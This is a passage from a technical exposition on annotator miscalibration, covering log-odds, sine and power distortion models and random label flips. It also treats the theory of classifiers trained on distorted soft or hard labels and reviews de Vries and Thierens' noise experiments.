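Second, they distort the probability of each item's most likely class, not of one fixed class. If the chance of infection is 0.2, the most likely class is "no infection", at 0.8, so their overprediction raises that class and lowers the probability of infection. An annotator who overpredicted infection itself would raise its probability to 0.376. In a two-class problem, their overprediction always moves a label away from one half, much as overextremity does. Their underprediction moves it towards one half and can move it past. For example, a most likely class at 0.6 drops to 0.315 before rescaling, which reverses the hard label. The classifiers they trained thus learned from simulated annotators who misjudge whichever class is most likely. The psychologists' half-range scale had the same ambiguity.

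### The linear-in-log-odds model

The sine curve is convenient, but its parameters don't correspond to anything an annotator does. Psychologists have more often used a model that is a straight line in log-odds:

logit q = γ · logit p + δ

where logit p is the log-odds of p. In terms of probabilities, the same model is

q = e^δ · p^γ / (e^δ · p^γ + (1−p)^γ)

The slope γ controls extremity. Values above 1 move the log-odds away from zero and give overextremity, while values between 0 and 1 move them toward zero and give underextremity. The intercept δ controls over- and underprediction. When γ = 1, the intercept multiplies the odds of every item by e^δ, so δ = 1 makes them about 2.7 times too high.

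| γ | δ | p = 0.01 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.405 | 0.644 | 0.916 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.197 | 0.595 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.059 | 0.308 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.333 | 0.449 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.145 | 0.547 | 0.978 |

The last row combines overextremity with overprediction, which the sine formula can't do with a single value of ε. The two biases work against each other at low probabilities, while at high probabilities both raise the annotator's reports. They cancel where logit p = δ/(1−γ), which here is a probability of 0.27. The reports are too low below that point and too high above it.

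For items with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, the rows with a single bias are similar to the sine model's, but they differ near 0 and 1. The sine model's underextremity turns a 1% chance into 1.9%, while γ = 0.5 turns it into 9.1%. For a rare class, where most items have probabilities near zero, the choice of formula could therefore matter more than the strength of the distortion.

The model also covers limiting cases. The colleague who wrote "41.25%" on every record has γ = 0 and δ = −0.35. If δ = 0 and γ grows without limit, probabilities above one half approach 1 and those below it approach 0. An annotator who picks the more likely class does the same thing, so converting a probability into a hard label amounts to infinite overextremity.

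Running the model backwards is easy, provided γ isn't zero:

logit p = (logit q − δ) / γ

This is again a straight line in log-odds, with slope 1/γ and intercept −δ/γ. A report of 0.547 from the annotator in the last row has log-odds of 0.19. Subtracting 1 and halving gives −0.41, the log-odds of the true probability, 0.4. The sine formula has no closed-form inverse, so a computer has to invert it numerically. In the log-odds model, a report of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so researchers who fit the model have to move such reports slightly inwards, for example to 0.001 and 0.999.

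#### Why a straight line?

The straight line follows from the account of case-based judgment, on which people neglect the base rate and the quality of the evidence. Let e be the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence in a record really changes the odds of infection. The true log-odds are then the log-odds of the base rate plus e. A judge who ignores the base rate and gives the evidence γ times its proper weight reports log-odds of γe. Replacing e with the true log-odds minus the base rate gives

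logit q = γ · logit p − γ · logit(base rate)

Misjudging how diagnostic the evidence is moves γ away from 1, and neglecting the base rate moves δ away from 0. The physician who moved between wards always wrote 90% or 10%, as if a record's appearance changed the odds by a factor of nine. On a ward where 25% of patients have an infection and the true factor is three, she has γ = 2 and δ = 2.20. Where the true factor is 27, she has γ = 0.67 and δ = 0.73. On wards where 75% have an infection, δ has the same size but the opposite sign. Fitting the model separately to each of these four cases would give four different pairs of parameters for her.

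Evidence for the line also comes from other fields. *Ubiquitous Log Odds* (Zhang and Maloney, 2012) compared how people distort probabilities and frequencies in many cognitive, perceptual and motor tasks, and found very similar patterns. The distortions follow the same family of curves, but the direction of the bias can differ. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people reported relative frequencies from a rapid series of displays. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones (γ below 1), but a few did the opposite.

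#### Two directions of fitting

Published values of these parameters need some care, because many researchers fit the line in the other direction, from the report to the truth. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) do so in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* to correct the labels that people on a crowdsourcing platform give to medical images. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) fits the line the same way for 300 novices who judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. In the first phase, the average slope from report to truth was about 0.28. With the fitted intercepts, a novice's "90%" corresponded to a true frequency of about two thirds.

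If the novices made no random errors, γ would be the inverse of their slope from report to truth, 1/0.28, or about 3.5. Random error lowers that slope, so 3.5 probably overstates how much the novices exaggerate. The inconsistent, unbiased annotator described earlier had a slope of one half, but her true γ was 1, not 2.

The direction of fitting may also explain part of the apparent conflict between these novices, who looked very overextreme, and the people who estimated frequencies, most of whom looked underextreme. The frequency study compared reports with the true value, while the blood-cell study grouped judgments by the report. Erev and colleagues showed that this difference alone can turn apparent underconfidence into apparent overconfidence. A noise model should predict the report from the truth, while a correction should predict the truth from the report.

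The notation is also easy to misread because several papers write the intercept as ln δ instead of δ. A perfectly calibrated judge has δ = 1 in those papers but δ = 0 here.

#### More than two classes

With two classes, the formula gives the probability of one, and the other gets the remainder. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) points out that applying the formula separately to both gives a different answer. With γ = 1 and δ = 1, for instance, an infection probability of 0.4 becomes 0.644, and the 0.6 for "no infection" becomes 0.803. These add up to 1.45, but an annotator can't overpredict both of two exclusive outcomes.

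With ten classes, one half is no longer the natural midpoint. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, replace it with 1/C, where C is the number of classes. Their formula has one parameter:

ln((C−1)q/(1−q)) = γ · ln((C−1)p/(1−p))

The multi-class formula was designed to correct economists' forecasts, but it can serve equally well as a noise model. If a picture has a 0.5 probability of showing a truck and there are ten possible classes, a truck is far more likely than the 0.1 a uniform guess would give it, so γ = 2 raises its probability to 0.9. The two-class formula would leave it at 0.5. Once every class has been distorted this way, the probabilities have to be rescaled so that they add up to 1.

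*Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) avoids the rescaling. It picks one class as a baseline and draws a separate line for the ratio of each other class to it:

ln(q_j/q_c) = γ_j · ln(p_j/p_c) + δ_j

Here c is the baseline class and j is any other class. Each class other than the baseline has its own slope and intercept, so the model can represent an annotator who overstates the probability of trucks but not of ships. With ten classes, the model has 18 parameters.

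### The power model and the inverse beta map

Machine learning researchers have also used other formulas. Shinoda, Kaji and Sugiyama (2020), in *Binary Classification from Positive Data with Skewed Confidence*, consider data sets that contain only members of one class, each with a confidence score. They distort the scores by raising them to a power:

q = p^k, with inverse p = q^(1/k)

A k below 1 gives overprediction and a k above 1 gives underprediction. Their experiments use k values of 0.3, 0.5, 2 and 4. The curve never crosses the diagonal between 0 and 1, so it can't represent overextremity or underextremity. They also mention an alternative that adds a constant to every score and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. That version loses information. For example, if the constant is 0.3, true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.95 both become 1.

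Ushio and colleagues distort their synthetic labels with the inverse of a correction method called beta calibration:

q = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^(1/a) · (1−b)/b)

Taking the log-odds of both sides gives logit q = (1/a) · logit p + logit b. This is the linear-in-log-odds model again, with γ = 1/a and δ = logit b. Their main example has a = 2 and b = 0.7, so γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.85. This annotator reports 0.7 when the true probability is 0.5, and her reports are too high whenever the true probability is below about 0.84.

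Ushio and colleagues' first result on distorted labels assumes only that g is increasing. Their second allows q = g(p) plus a random error that averages zero, but requires the slope of g to stay above some positive constant. Otherwise, where g is nearly flat, a small error in q would correspond to a large error in the estimate of p. Vote shares can be modeled this way. If m annotators each vote for a class with probability g(p), the class's share of the votes equals g(p) plus a random error with a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√m), which is 0.07 with 50 votes and 0.29 with three.

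### What random flips do to the probabilities

Random label noise seems quite unlike any of these curves. But it also changes the relationship between p and the labels in a systematic way. Take a large number of items that all have true probability p. A share p of them belong to the class, and a share 1 − p don't. Suppose an annotator wrongly labels a member of the class as a non-member with probability ρ1, and a non-member as a member with probability ρ0. The share of these items that end up with the positive label is

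q = (1−ρ1)·p + ρ0·(1−p) = (1−ρ0−ρ1)·p + ρ0

This is a straight line on the probability scale, running from ρ0 at p = 0 to 1−ρ1 at p = 1. If the two rates are equal, the line is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it at p = 1/2, so high probabilities come out too low and low ones too high, which is underextremity. Someone who saw only the label frequencies might mistake the annotator's carelessness for excessive caution.

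Unequal rates can imitate other patterns. If the annotator wrongly adds the positive label to 20% of non-members but never misses a member, true probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 become 0.36, 0.52 and 0.84, which is overprediction. If she makes only the opposite mistake, the result is underprediction. Overextremity is the one pattern that random flips can't produce, because the slope 1−ρ0−ρ1 is never more than 1. (Random error in *stated* probabilities looks like overextremity only when we group items by the report, whereas the line here groups them by the truth.)

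The comparison below sets symmetric flips of 20% beside the two curved models of underextremity.

| True probability | 20% flips | γ = 0.5, δ = 0 | Sine, ε = 2, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The flip and log-odds models never differ by more than two percentage points when the true probability is between 0.1 and 0.9, but they differ by more than eleven at 0.99. Even if we knew the true probabilities, we would need about 4,000 labels on items at 0.7 for the gap to reach two standard errors, compared with about 50 on items at 0.99. Obvious items are the most useful for telling the models apart because a careless annotator gets a fifth of them wrong, while a miscalibrated one gets nearly all of them right and errs on the doubtful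 items.

De Vries and Thierens also include random noise in their experiments, and the straight line describes its effect on soft labels. They split the chance of a flip evenly among the wrong classes and apply the resulting transition matrix to each soft label. With two classes and a flip rate of 20%, a label of 0.9 always becomes 0.74. They observe that this is deterministic, so they add randomness by varying the strength from item to item, as they do with the sine curves. Their comparison between random noise and miscalibration is therefore largely between a straight distortion function and curved ones.

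### What a single curve leaves out

All the distortion functions above give two items with the same p the same average report, whatever the items contain. The coin experiments contradict this, because people overestimated the probability of a bias after five tosses and underestimated the same probability after seventeen, which no function of p alone can reproduce. An annotator might likewise be too sure of infection in a record with one dramatic symptom and not sure enough in a record with many mild ones, even if infection is equally likely in both. Because this error depends on the content of the record, a classifier can learn it as if it were a real feature of the data.

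A single curve for a whole group can also hide differences between annotators. Suppose half the annotators have γ = 2 and the other half γ = 0.5. For an item at 0.8, the first half report 0.94 and the second half 0.67. The average is 0.80, so the group looks well calibrated although nobody in it is. Epping and colleagues fit separate parameters for each worker because people's biases differ so much. In the blood-cell study, some novices spread their answers almost evenly over the scale, while others repeatedly used a few values near certainty.

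One person's curve can also change over time. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* describes how people's frequency judgments adapt from one trial to the next. The way a project is run can cause larger shifts. On the platform that Epping and colleagues studied, workers received feedback on some images but not on others, and a fifth of the images without feedback showed blasts. Workers missed fewer of these blasts and raised more false alarms when half of the feedback images showed blasts than when a fifth did. In the log-odds model, the higher share of blasts in the feedback images seems to have raised δ.

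The slope can change too. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, one group of novices made 100 judgments and saw an AI system's rather cautious probability after each one. Their average slope from report to truth then rose from 0.29 to 0.55, but their ability to tell the cells apart improved no more than in the groups that saw more confident probabilities or none. They had learned to be less certain overall, but not which cells to be less certain about. A distortion function fitted to their first hundred labels would have been badly wrong for their last hundred.

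## What does a classifier learn from miscalibrated labels in theory?

The effect of miscalibrated labels on a classifier is easiest to work out in an ideal case. Suppose every annotator report follows one fixed distortion function, q = g(p). Suppose also that the classifier sees everything the annotator saw, has unlimited labelled items and is flexible enough to fit any pattern in them. Sampling error then disappears, so anything still wrong with the classifier comes from the labels.

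### Training on soft labels

Take all the records with the same content and suppose their soft labels average q̄. The classifier has to give all of them the same probability, f, and training looks for the f with the lowest average loss. With log loss, the average loss on these records is

−q̄ · ln f − (1−q̄) · ln(1−f)

The slope of this expression in f is (f−q̄)/(f(1−f)), which is zero only when f = q̄. With squared loss, the average loss is (f−q̄)² plus the variance of the labels. That variance doesn't depend on f, so the best f is again q̄. With either loss, the classifier learns the average reported probability, which is g(p) when all the reports follow the curve.

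The classifier therefore copies the annotator, including the bias. If g is increasing, an item with a higher true probability still gets a higher output, so the ranking and the AUC are the same as they would be with perfect labels.

The distortion does hide how good that ranking is. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) gives a formula for calculating the highest AUC any classifier could reach from the true probabilities. If these are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If we instead use the reports of an annotator so overextreme that she writes only 0 and 1, the formula gives 1. When an unknown increasing function has distorted the soft labels, the paper's method also needs some ordinary hard labels.

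The classifier learns the annotator's miscalibration. If the annotator has γ = 2, the classifier gives 0.94 to items whose true probability is 0.8. Checking it against more labels from the same annotator won't reveal the problem, because hard labels drawn from her reports would also be positive 94% of the time on those items. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) studies a related case in which annotators' error rates depend on the true class. It shows that calibration error measured against such labels is generally biased, and that a larger test set doesn't remove the bias. If the test labels contain more positives than the classifier predicted, its probabilities may be too low or the annotators may be labeling too many items positive.

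Miscalibration also changes decisions. A rule that acts when the classifier's output exceeds t really acts when the true probability exceeds g⁻¹(t). In the log-odds model, this is

logit g⁻¹(t) = (logit t − δ)/γ

| γ | δ | A threshold of 0.2 acts as | A threshold of 0.5 acts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.084 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.233 | 0.378 |
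| 0.5 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.119 |

Suppose a hospital wants to treat every patient whose chance of infection is above 20%. With labels from the overextreme annotator in the second row, it would fail to treat patients whose chance is between 20% and 33%. With labels from the overpredicting annotator in the first row, it would treat everyone whose chance is above 8%.

Extremity alone has no effect on a threshold of 0.5, but it changes how far a given amount of overprediction moves that threshold. With δ = 1, the effective threshold is 0.378 if the annotator is also overextreme and 0.119 if she is underextreme. An underextreme annotator who overpredicts infection may therefore do more damage than an overextreme one with the same δ.

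### Three uses of the same judgments

Many classifiers accept only hard labels. One workaround is to enter each item once for every class and weight each copy by the probability reported for that class, a method de Vries and Thierens include in their comparison. Under log loss, this is identical to training on the soft label. Another is to draw a hard label at random, so that a record marked 70% becomes "infection" with probability 0.7. The drawn labels still average q, so the classifier again learns g(p), but it needs more items because each draw adds random variation.

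The most common method is to keep only the likelier class. A record then gets the label "infection" whenever g(p) > 1/2, that is, whenever p > g⁻¹(1/2). This step removes the effect of pure overextremity and underextremity, because both leave a probability of 1/2 unchanged, but overprediction moves the decision boundary.

The sine model with ε = 1 and β = 0.3 shows how much this can matter. The annotator reports 0.5 when

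p + 0.3 · sin(πp) = 0.5

which gives p ≈ 0.273. Every item with a true probability between 0.273 and 0.5 gets the positive label, although the negative class is likelier. On an item with probability p, the positive label is wrong with probability 1−p and the negative label with probability p, so the extra chance of error is 1−2p. If p is uniform on [0, 1], the best possible error rate is 25%. Adding up 1−2p between 0.273 and 0.5 gives (0.5−0.273)², or about 5.15 percentage points, so the error rate rises to about 30.15%. More data doesn't help, since it only locates the wrong boundary more precisely.

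The table compares the methods for the same uniform spread of p, using a threshold of 0.5 for every classifier.

| Labels | Annotator | Boundary on p | Error rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, or drawn at random | Calibrated or purely over- or underextreme | 0.5 | 25% | 0.83 |
| Soft, or drawn at random | Overpredicting, β = 0.3 | 0.273 | 30.15% | 0.83 |
| Likelier class | Calibrated or purely over- or underextreme | 0.5 | 25% | 0.75 |
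| Likelier class | Overpredicting, β = 0.3 | 0.273 | 30.15% | 0.70 |

Keeping only the likelier class as the label lowers the AUC even when the annotator is perfectly calibrated, because the classifier learns to output only 0 or 1 and no longer ranks items on the same side of the boundary. It also makes overprediction harder to correct. With soft labels, raising the threshold from 0.5 to g(0.5) = 0.8 restores the ideal boundary. With likelier-class labels, items with true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9 both get an output of 1, so no threshold can separate them.

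### Random flips leave the boundary in place

In this example, overprediction changes 23% of the labels of the more likely class. Flipping 23% of them at random instead would leave the error rate at 25%. Symmetric flips at a rate ρ below one half move the share of positive labels closer to one half but never past it, so with unlimited data the classifier still learns the ideal boundary.

Label flips increase the number of labels we need. To establish from hard labels that items at 0.7 are more likely positive than negative, we need a number roughly proportional to the variance of a label divided by the squared distance between the share of positive labels and one half. With clean labels drawn according to p, this ratio is 0.21/0.2², or about 5. With 20% flips, the share of positive labels falls to 0.62 and the ratio rises to 0.236/0.12², or about 16. We therefore need about three times as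 many labels, but once we have them, the flips do no further harm to this decision.

Only the threshold of one half has this protection. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that when labels are flipped symmetrically at rate ρ, a threshold t on the true probability corresponds to t + ρ(1−2t) on the noisy one. If 20% of labels are flipped, a hospital that wants to treat patients whose true risk is above 20% should set the classifier's threshold at 32%. If it keeps the threshold at 20%, it will treat almost everyone, because a classifier trained on these labels never gives a probability below 20%.

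### When the flip rate depends on the class

If annotators miss positives more often than they invent them, or the reverse, the boundary at one half moves too. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give its new position. If ρ1 is again the flip rate for members of the class and ρ0 the rate for non-members, a classifier trained on these labels puts its boundary at

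p = (1/2 − ρ0)/(1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

With ρ0 = 0.2 and ρ1 = 0, that is 0.375. The result resembles mild overprediction, but here two constants describe the whole distortion, and anyone who knows them can undo it. Natarajan and colleagues prove this for two methods. One replaces the loss for each observed label y with

[(1−ρ₋y) · loss(y) − ρy · loss(−y)] / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

where −y is the opposite label, and ρy and ρ₋y are the flip rates for items whose true classes are y and −y. Averaged over the random flips, this corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. The other method gives errors on observed negatives a weight of (1−ρ1+ρ0)/2 and errors on observed positives the remainder. In the example, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which moves the boundary back to 0.5. With enough data and a sufficiently rich set of models, both methods approach the lowest possible error rate. The proofs assume known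 flip rates, although in practice the researchers tune them on held-out data.

The ranking needs no such correction. According to *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a classifier can learn the best scoring function directly from labels with class-dependent flips, so the only difficulty is the decision boundary. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for methods that train on AUC, but notes that the noise can still affect learning from a limited sample.

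These guarantees concern averages over many items. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the errors that remain for individuals as a "lottery of mistakes". In its example, a disease affects 10% of patients and a test misses 10% of the cases. Only 1% of all results are wrong, but any patient with a negative result might have the disease. Even training with the corrected loss can't identify which labels flipped. The extra errors from overprediction are more predictable, since they all fall on items between 0.273 and 0.5 in the overprediction example.

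Two constant flip rates can't describe overprediction of this kind. To express the annotator's reports as label flips, we can calculate the share of non-members that would have to become positives to raise p to q. At β = 0.3, that share is 22% for items at p = 0.2, 48% at 0.4 and 88% at 0.8. A correction that assumes one rate for all non-members would be wrong at almost every value of p, even if it happened to put the boundary in the right place.

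The difference between a straight and a curved distortion also matters for the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the two classes. The best classifier on this measure calls an item positive when its probability exceeds the base rate. Class-dependent flips leave that classifier unchanged, because a straight line maps the average of p to the average of q. Menon and colleagues note that this fails when flip rates vary from item to item. In the overprediction example, the reports average 0.69, which corresponds to a true probability of 0.40. That boundary is below the correct value of 0.5, but much closer to it than 0.273.

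### When the flip rate depends on the item

Annotators make more errors on difficult items, so a constant error rate for each class is often unrealistic. Menon and colleagues prove that the boundary at one half stays in place even if each item has its own flip rate, provided that the rate is the same for both classes and below one half. They also prove that if no item's flip rate exceeds 40%, a classifier's excess error on clean labels is at most five times its excess error on noisy ones.

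Underextremity is a case of this. Hard labels drawn from the reports of an annotator with γ = 0.5 and δ = 0 have the same distribution as clean labels with symmetric flips of 22% on items at 0.8 and 8% on items at 0.99. Overextremity has no such equivalent, because the flip rates would have to be negative, but it still leaves the boundary in place.

For the AUC, Menon and colleagues allow different flip rates for the two classes. Flips must become more common as p approaches 1/2 from either side, and the flip rate of members minus that of non-members must never increase with p. Under these conditions, the noisy probability rises with the true one, and the scoring function with the best AUC on noisy labels also has the best AUC on clean ones. Overprediction at β = 0.3 doesn't meet the conditions when we write it as flips of non-members, since those flips keep getting more common above one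 half. The AUC result still holds, because it only needs the noisy probability to rise with the true one, which an increasing g guarantees.

More recent theorems make weaker assumptions about the noise and reach more pessimistic conclusions. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, let the flip rate depend on both the item and its class in almost any way. In the worst case, the excess error then cannot fall below a level proportional to the average noise rate, however large the sample. They conclude that learning from such labels requires either some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. The more optimistic results are consistent with this because they all restrict how the noise can vary.

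Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, locate the damage more precisely. They define the relative signal strength of an item, which with two classes is

(q − 1/2)/(p − 1/2), or zero if this ratio is negative

Symmetric flips of 20% give every item a strength of 0.6. Overprediction gives many items a strength above 1, but items between 0.273 and 0.5 have a strength of zero because p and q lie on opposite sides of one half. Zhu and colleagues prove that with two classes, no method trained only on noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below half the share of items with little or no signal. They also prove that training as if the labels were clean comes close to the best possible guarantee.

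That floor is a worst case. In the overprediction example, 23% of items have no signal, so the floor would be about 11 percentage points, but the actual loss is about 5. The loss is smaller because the affected items are doubtful, and choosing the less likely class for a doubtful item raises the error rate less than it would for an obvious one. The theorem also doesn't rule out correction by someone who knows g, because g is information beyond the noisy labels.

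### Random errors in stated probabilities

So far, each annotator has reported exactly g(p). Real reports also contain random errors, and the classifier learns the average report on the probability scale. Errors that cancel in log-odds don't cancel in probability, which is why the unbiased but inconsistent annotator's reports for items at 0.90 averaged only 0.87. An error of +1 in log-odds raises her report from 0.90 to 0.96, while an error of −1 lowers it to 0.77. Near the bottom of the scale, errors raise a report by more than they lower it, so averaging pulls labels towards one half from both ends. If the standard deviation of her errors were 2 instead of 1, her reports for items at 0.90 would average about 0.80.

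As a result, her calibration curve looks badly overextreme, but a classifier trained on her soft labels is slightly underextreme. This is because the curve groups items by her report, while the classifier averages her reports over items with the same content. Using her curve to correct the classifier's outputs would pull them further towards one half when they are already too close to it.

Random error can also hide a bias. If an annotator doubles the true log-odds and then adds random error with a standard deviation of about 2.8, a classifier trained on the resulting labels would be nearly calibrated. A well-calibrated classifier is therefore weak evidence that its annotators were well calibrated.

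### Where the theory stops

With little data, a distorted soft label can still be more useful than an accurate hard one. De Vries and Thierens tested this by drawing points from two overlapping bell-shaped clusters and estimating the centre of one cluster. Accurate soft labels gave better estimates than accurate hard labels at every sample size, with the largest advantage in small samples. One soft label of 0.75 carries about as much information as four hard-labelled points in the same place. When De Vries and Thierens added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the soft labels only, soft labels still gave better estimates in small samples, but hard labels did better in larger ones.

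In samples of more than about 50, the disadvantage of the noisy soft labels was greater when the class was rarer, probably because the simulation cut off the probabilities at 0 and 1. An item with a true probability of 0.01 then receives a label of 0.045 on average. For a rare class, the many items that almost certainly don't belong to it therefore pull its estimated centre towards the other cluster, and adding more data doesn't remove this bias.

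The results can also fail when the model isn't flexible. Logistic regression models the log-odds as a weighted sum of the item's features. It handles the linear-in-log-odds distortion well, because multiplying a weighted sum by γ and adding δ gives another weighted sum. Random flips are worse for it, because they keep the noisy probability away from 0 and 1, so the log-odds are no longer a weighted sum of the features. Menon and colleagues cite Long and Servedio's 2008 result that even symmetric flips can make some standard linear methods little better than guessing. They suggest using Isotron, an algorithm that learns the weights together with an increasing curve of any shape. In a test on handwritten sixes and sevens where 45% of the training labels had flipped, mostly on ambiguous digits, Isotron reached 81% accuracy and an ordinary linear method reached 69%.

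The most serious distortions change the order of the items. Menon and colleagues give an example in which non-members receive a false positive label only if their true probability is at most one half. If half of those non-members do, an item at 0.4 gets a noisy probability of 0.7, while an item at 0.6 stays at 0.6. The simulated underprediction that de Vries and Thierens use can also reverse the order, because it lowers the probability of whichever class is more likely. At β = 0.3, an item at 0.6 gets a lower reported probability than an item at 0.4. In both cases, a classifier that fits the labels perfectly still ranks some pairs of items in the wrong order.

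The order of patients can also change when no single calibration curve describes the annotator, as with the annotator who is too sure of infection when a record includes a dramatic symptom. Suppose she reports 0.7 for these records although infection is only 40% likely. The classifier then ranks these patients above patients she correctly judged to have a 50% risk. Changing the threshold or stretching the probability scale can't fix that ranking.

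## What happened when classifiers were trained on miscalibrated labels?

In theory, distorting soft labels with a fixed, increasing function makes a classifier's probabilities inaccurate but doesn't change how it ranks items. This may not hold in practice, because training sets are limited, many classifiers are simple, and annotators don't follow one curve exactly, so researchers have also run experiments. De Vries and Thierens tested all four patterns of miscalibration on the same data. Other experiments cover a single pattern or use human labels whose distortion nobody has measured.

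De Vries and Thierens simulated two overlapping clusters with samples of 4 to 10,000 points. Clean hard labels outperformed soft labels with random errors once the sample was large enough. Annotation projects can seldom choose between the two, because their hard labels come from the same annotators as their soft labels and contain the same errors. In their main experiment, de Vries and Thierens distorted the soft labels first and then derived the hard labels from them.

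### Building data with known probabilities

The researchers started from 17 public data sets on subjects such as wine quality, credit applications and spam, each with 690 to 12,958 items and 2 to 11 classes. To get true probabilities, they used the SYNLABEL framework (de Vries, 2023). For the noise experiments, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the real data, then replaced the original labels with the forest's predictions. These labels are correct by definition, because the forest's predictions now define each item's class.

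The uncertainty comes from hiding some of the features. Suppose the forest classifies wines by their alcohol and acidity, and the researchers hide the acidity. For each wine, they draw 1,000 possible acidity values, run the forest on each and count the predictions. If 700 of the 1,000 predictions are "good", the soft label is 0.7 good and 0.3 bad. Hiding more features makes the labels less certain, so the researchers made a low-uncertainty and a high-uncertainty version of each data set.

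These soft labels may differ from the true probabilities. The paper describes drawing the hidden features from their marginal distributions, which suggests that the draws ignore the visible features. If a wine's visible pH nearly determines its hidden acidity, someone who sees the pH can be almost sure of the class, but draws that ignore the pH would produce a less certain label. The "clean" labels would then be somewhat underextreme before anyone distorted them.

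### Methods and measures

De Vries and Thierens added six types of noise at strengths from 0 to 0.3. Two were random flips, spread evenly over the wrong classes in one version and unevenly in the other. The other four were the sine patterns. For each setting, they randomly split the data 250 times, with 70% for training and 30% for testing.

The hard-label methods use only the most likely class, sometimes weighted by its probability. The soft-label methods use the whole label, either by drawing a class at random or by entering the item once for each class with a weight. The researchers tested both kinds as single classifiers and as ensembles, which average the predictions of several classifiers trained on different samples of the data. They ran every method with four base classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine, naive Bayes and a decision tree.

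They measured AUC against the correct hard labels. They also measured the total variation distance (TVD) between the predicted probabilities P and the undistorted soft label Q, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over the classes:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P_c − Q_c|

With two classes, TVD is the difference between the two probabilities, so a prediction of 0.9 for an item whose probability is 0.7 has a distance of 0.2. A lower TVD is better. TVD should show miscalibration more directly than AUC.

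### Results by type of noise

Without noise, the best soft-label ensemble significantly beat the best hard-label methods on both measures with three of the four base classifiers. With the fourth, naive Bayes, it did not differ significantly from the hard-label ensemble. De Vries and Thierens also tried dropping the least certain items from training, but on average this never beat an ordinary hard-label ensemble.

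With noise, the best methods were as follows.

| Noise | Measure | Labels fairly certain at the start | Labels uncertain at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | AUC | Hard-label ensembles equal or slightly ahead at high strengths | Soft-label ensembles |
| Random flips | TVD | Hard-label methods at high strengths | Hard-label ensembles overall, but it varied by base classifier |
| All four miscalibration patterns | AUC | Soft-label ensembles | Soft-label ensembles |
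| All four miscalibration patterns | TVD | Roughly even | Soft-label ensembles |

Soft-label ensembles generally got worse as miscalibration increased. The hard-label methods often improved at first, then levelled off or declined.

Bad labels probably helped because mild noise can restore some of the information that hard labels lose. A hard label records only the likelier class, so it is the same for an item at 55% and one at 95%. With two classes and underprediction of strength 0.1, random variation in strength between items reverses about half of the hard labels on items at 55% and almost none on items at 70%. Doubtful items then get mixed labels while clear ones keep consistent labels, so the classifier can learn which items are doubtful. At a strength of 0.3, most hard labels on items at 60% are reversed, and the benefit is gone.

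This explanation doesn't work for overprediction, which almost never changes which of two classes is likelier. Any improvement there would have to come from data sets with more classes, or from the methods that weight each item by its top probability.

When the labels were fairly certain, mild overprediction and overextremity also improved the soft-label ensembles, bringing their probabilities closer to the undistorted labels. Averaging many classifiers tends to give moderate probabilities, and a little exaggeration in the labels may have offset that.

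### How far the comparison goes

Equal strengths don't mean equal amounts of noise, as de Vries and Thierens warn, and the noise types also affect different items. The results therefore don't establish that soft labels cope well with miscalibration and badly with random noise. The table shows each type applied at a strength of 0.3 to the likelier of two classes, before any random variation or rescaling.

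| Noise | Item at 60% | Item at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 54% | 68% |
| Overprediction | 89% | 99.7% |
| Underprediction | 31% | 90% |
| Overextremity | 69% | 99.6% |
| Underextremity | 51% | 90% |

Random flips distort confident labels the most, whereas the sine patterns of miscalibration barely change them. A data set with low uncertainty consists mostly of confident labels, so it is not surprising that soft-label methods lost their lead on such a data set under random flips but kept it under miscalibration.

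The random noise also hardly affected the hard labels. In an ordinary simulation, a flip rate of 30% changes 30% of them. Here the flips are blended into each soft label, and the more likely class nearly always keeps the highest probability. With two classes, the hard label changes only if an item's random multiplier exceeds 1.67, which happens for about 9% of items at the highest noise strength. With four classes, the label changes for about 0.1% of items. The good results of hard-label methods under random noise may therefore not carry over to annotators who press the wrong key 30% of the time.

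The distortion applies to the most likely class, so "overprediction" in these results means too much confidence in that class. The experiment therefore doesn't test an annotator who overstates infection on every record. In the nine data sets with more than two classes, the "overextremity" formula can even make a label less extreme. For example, if the most likely class has a probability of 40%, the formula at full strength lowers it to 31%.

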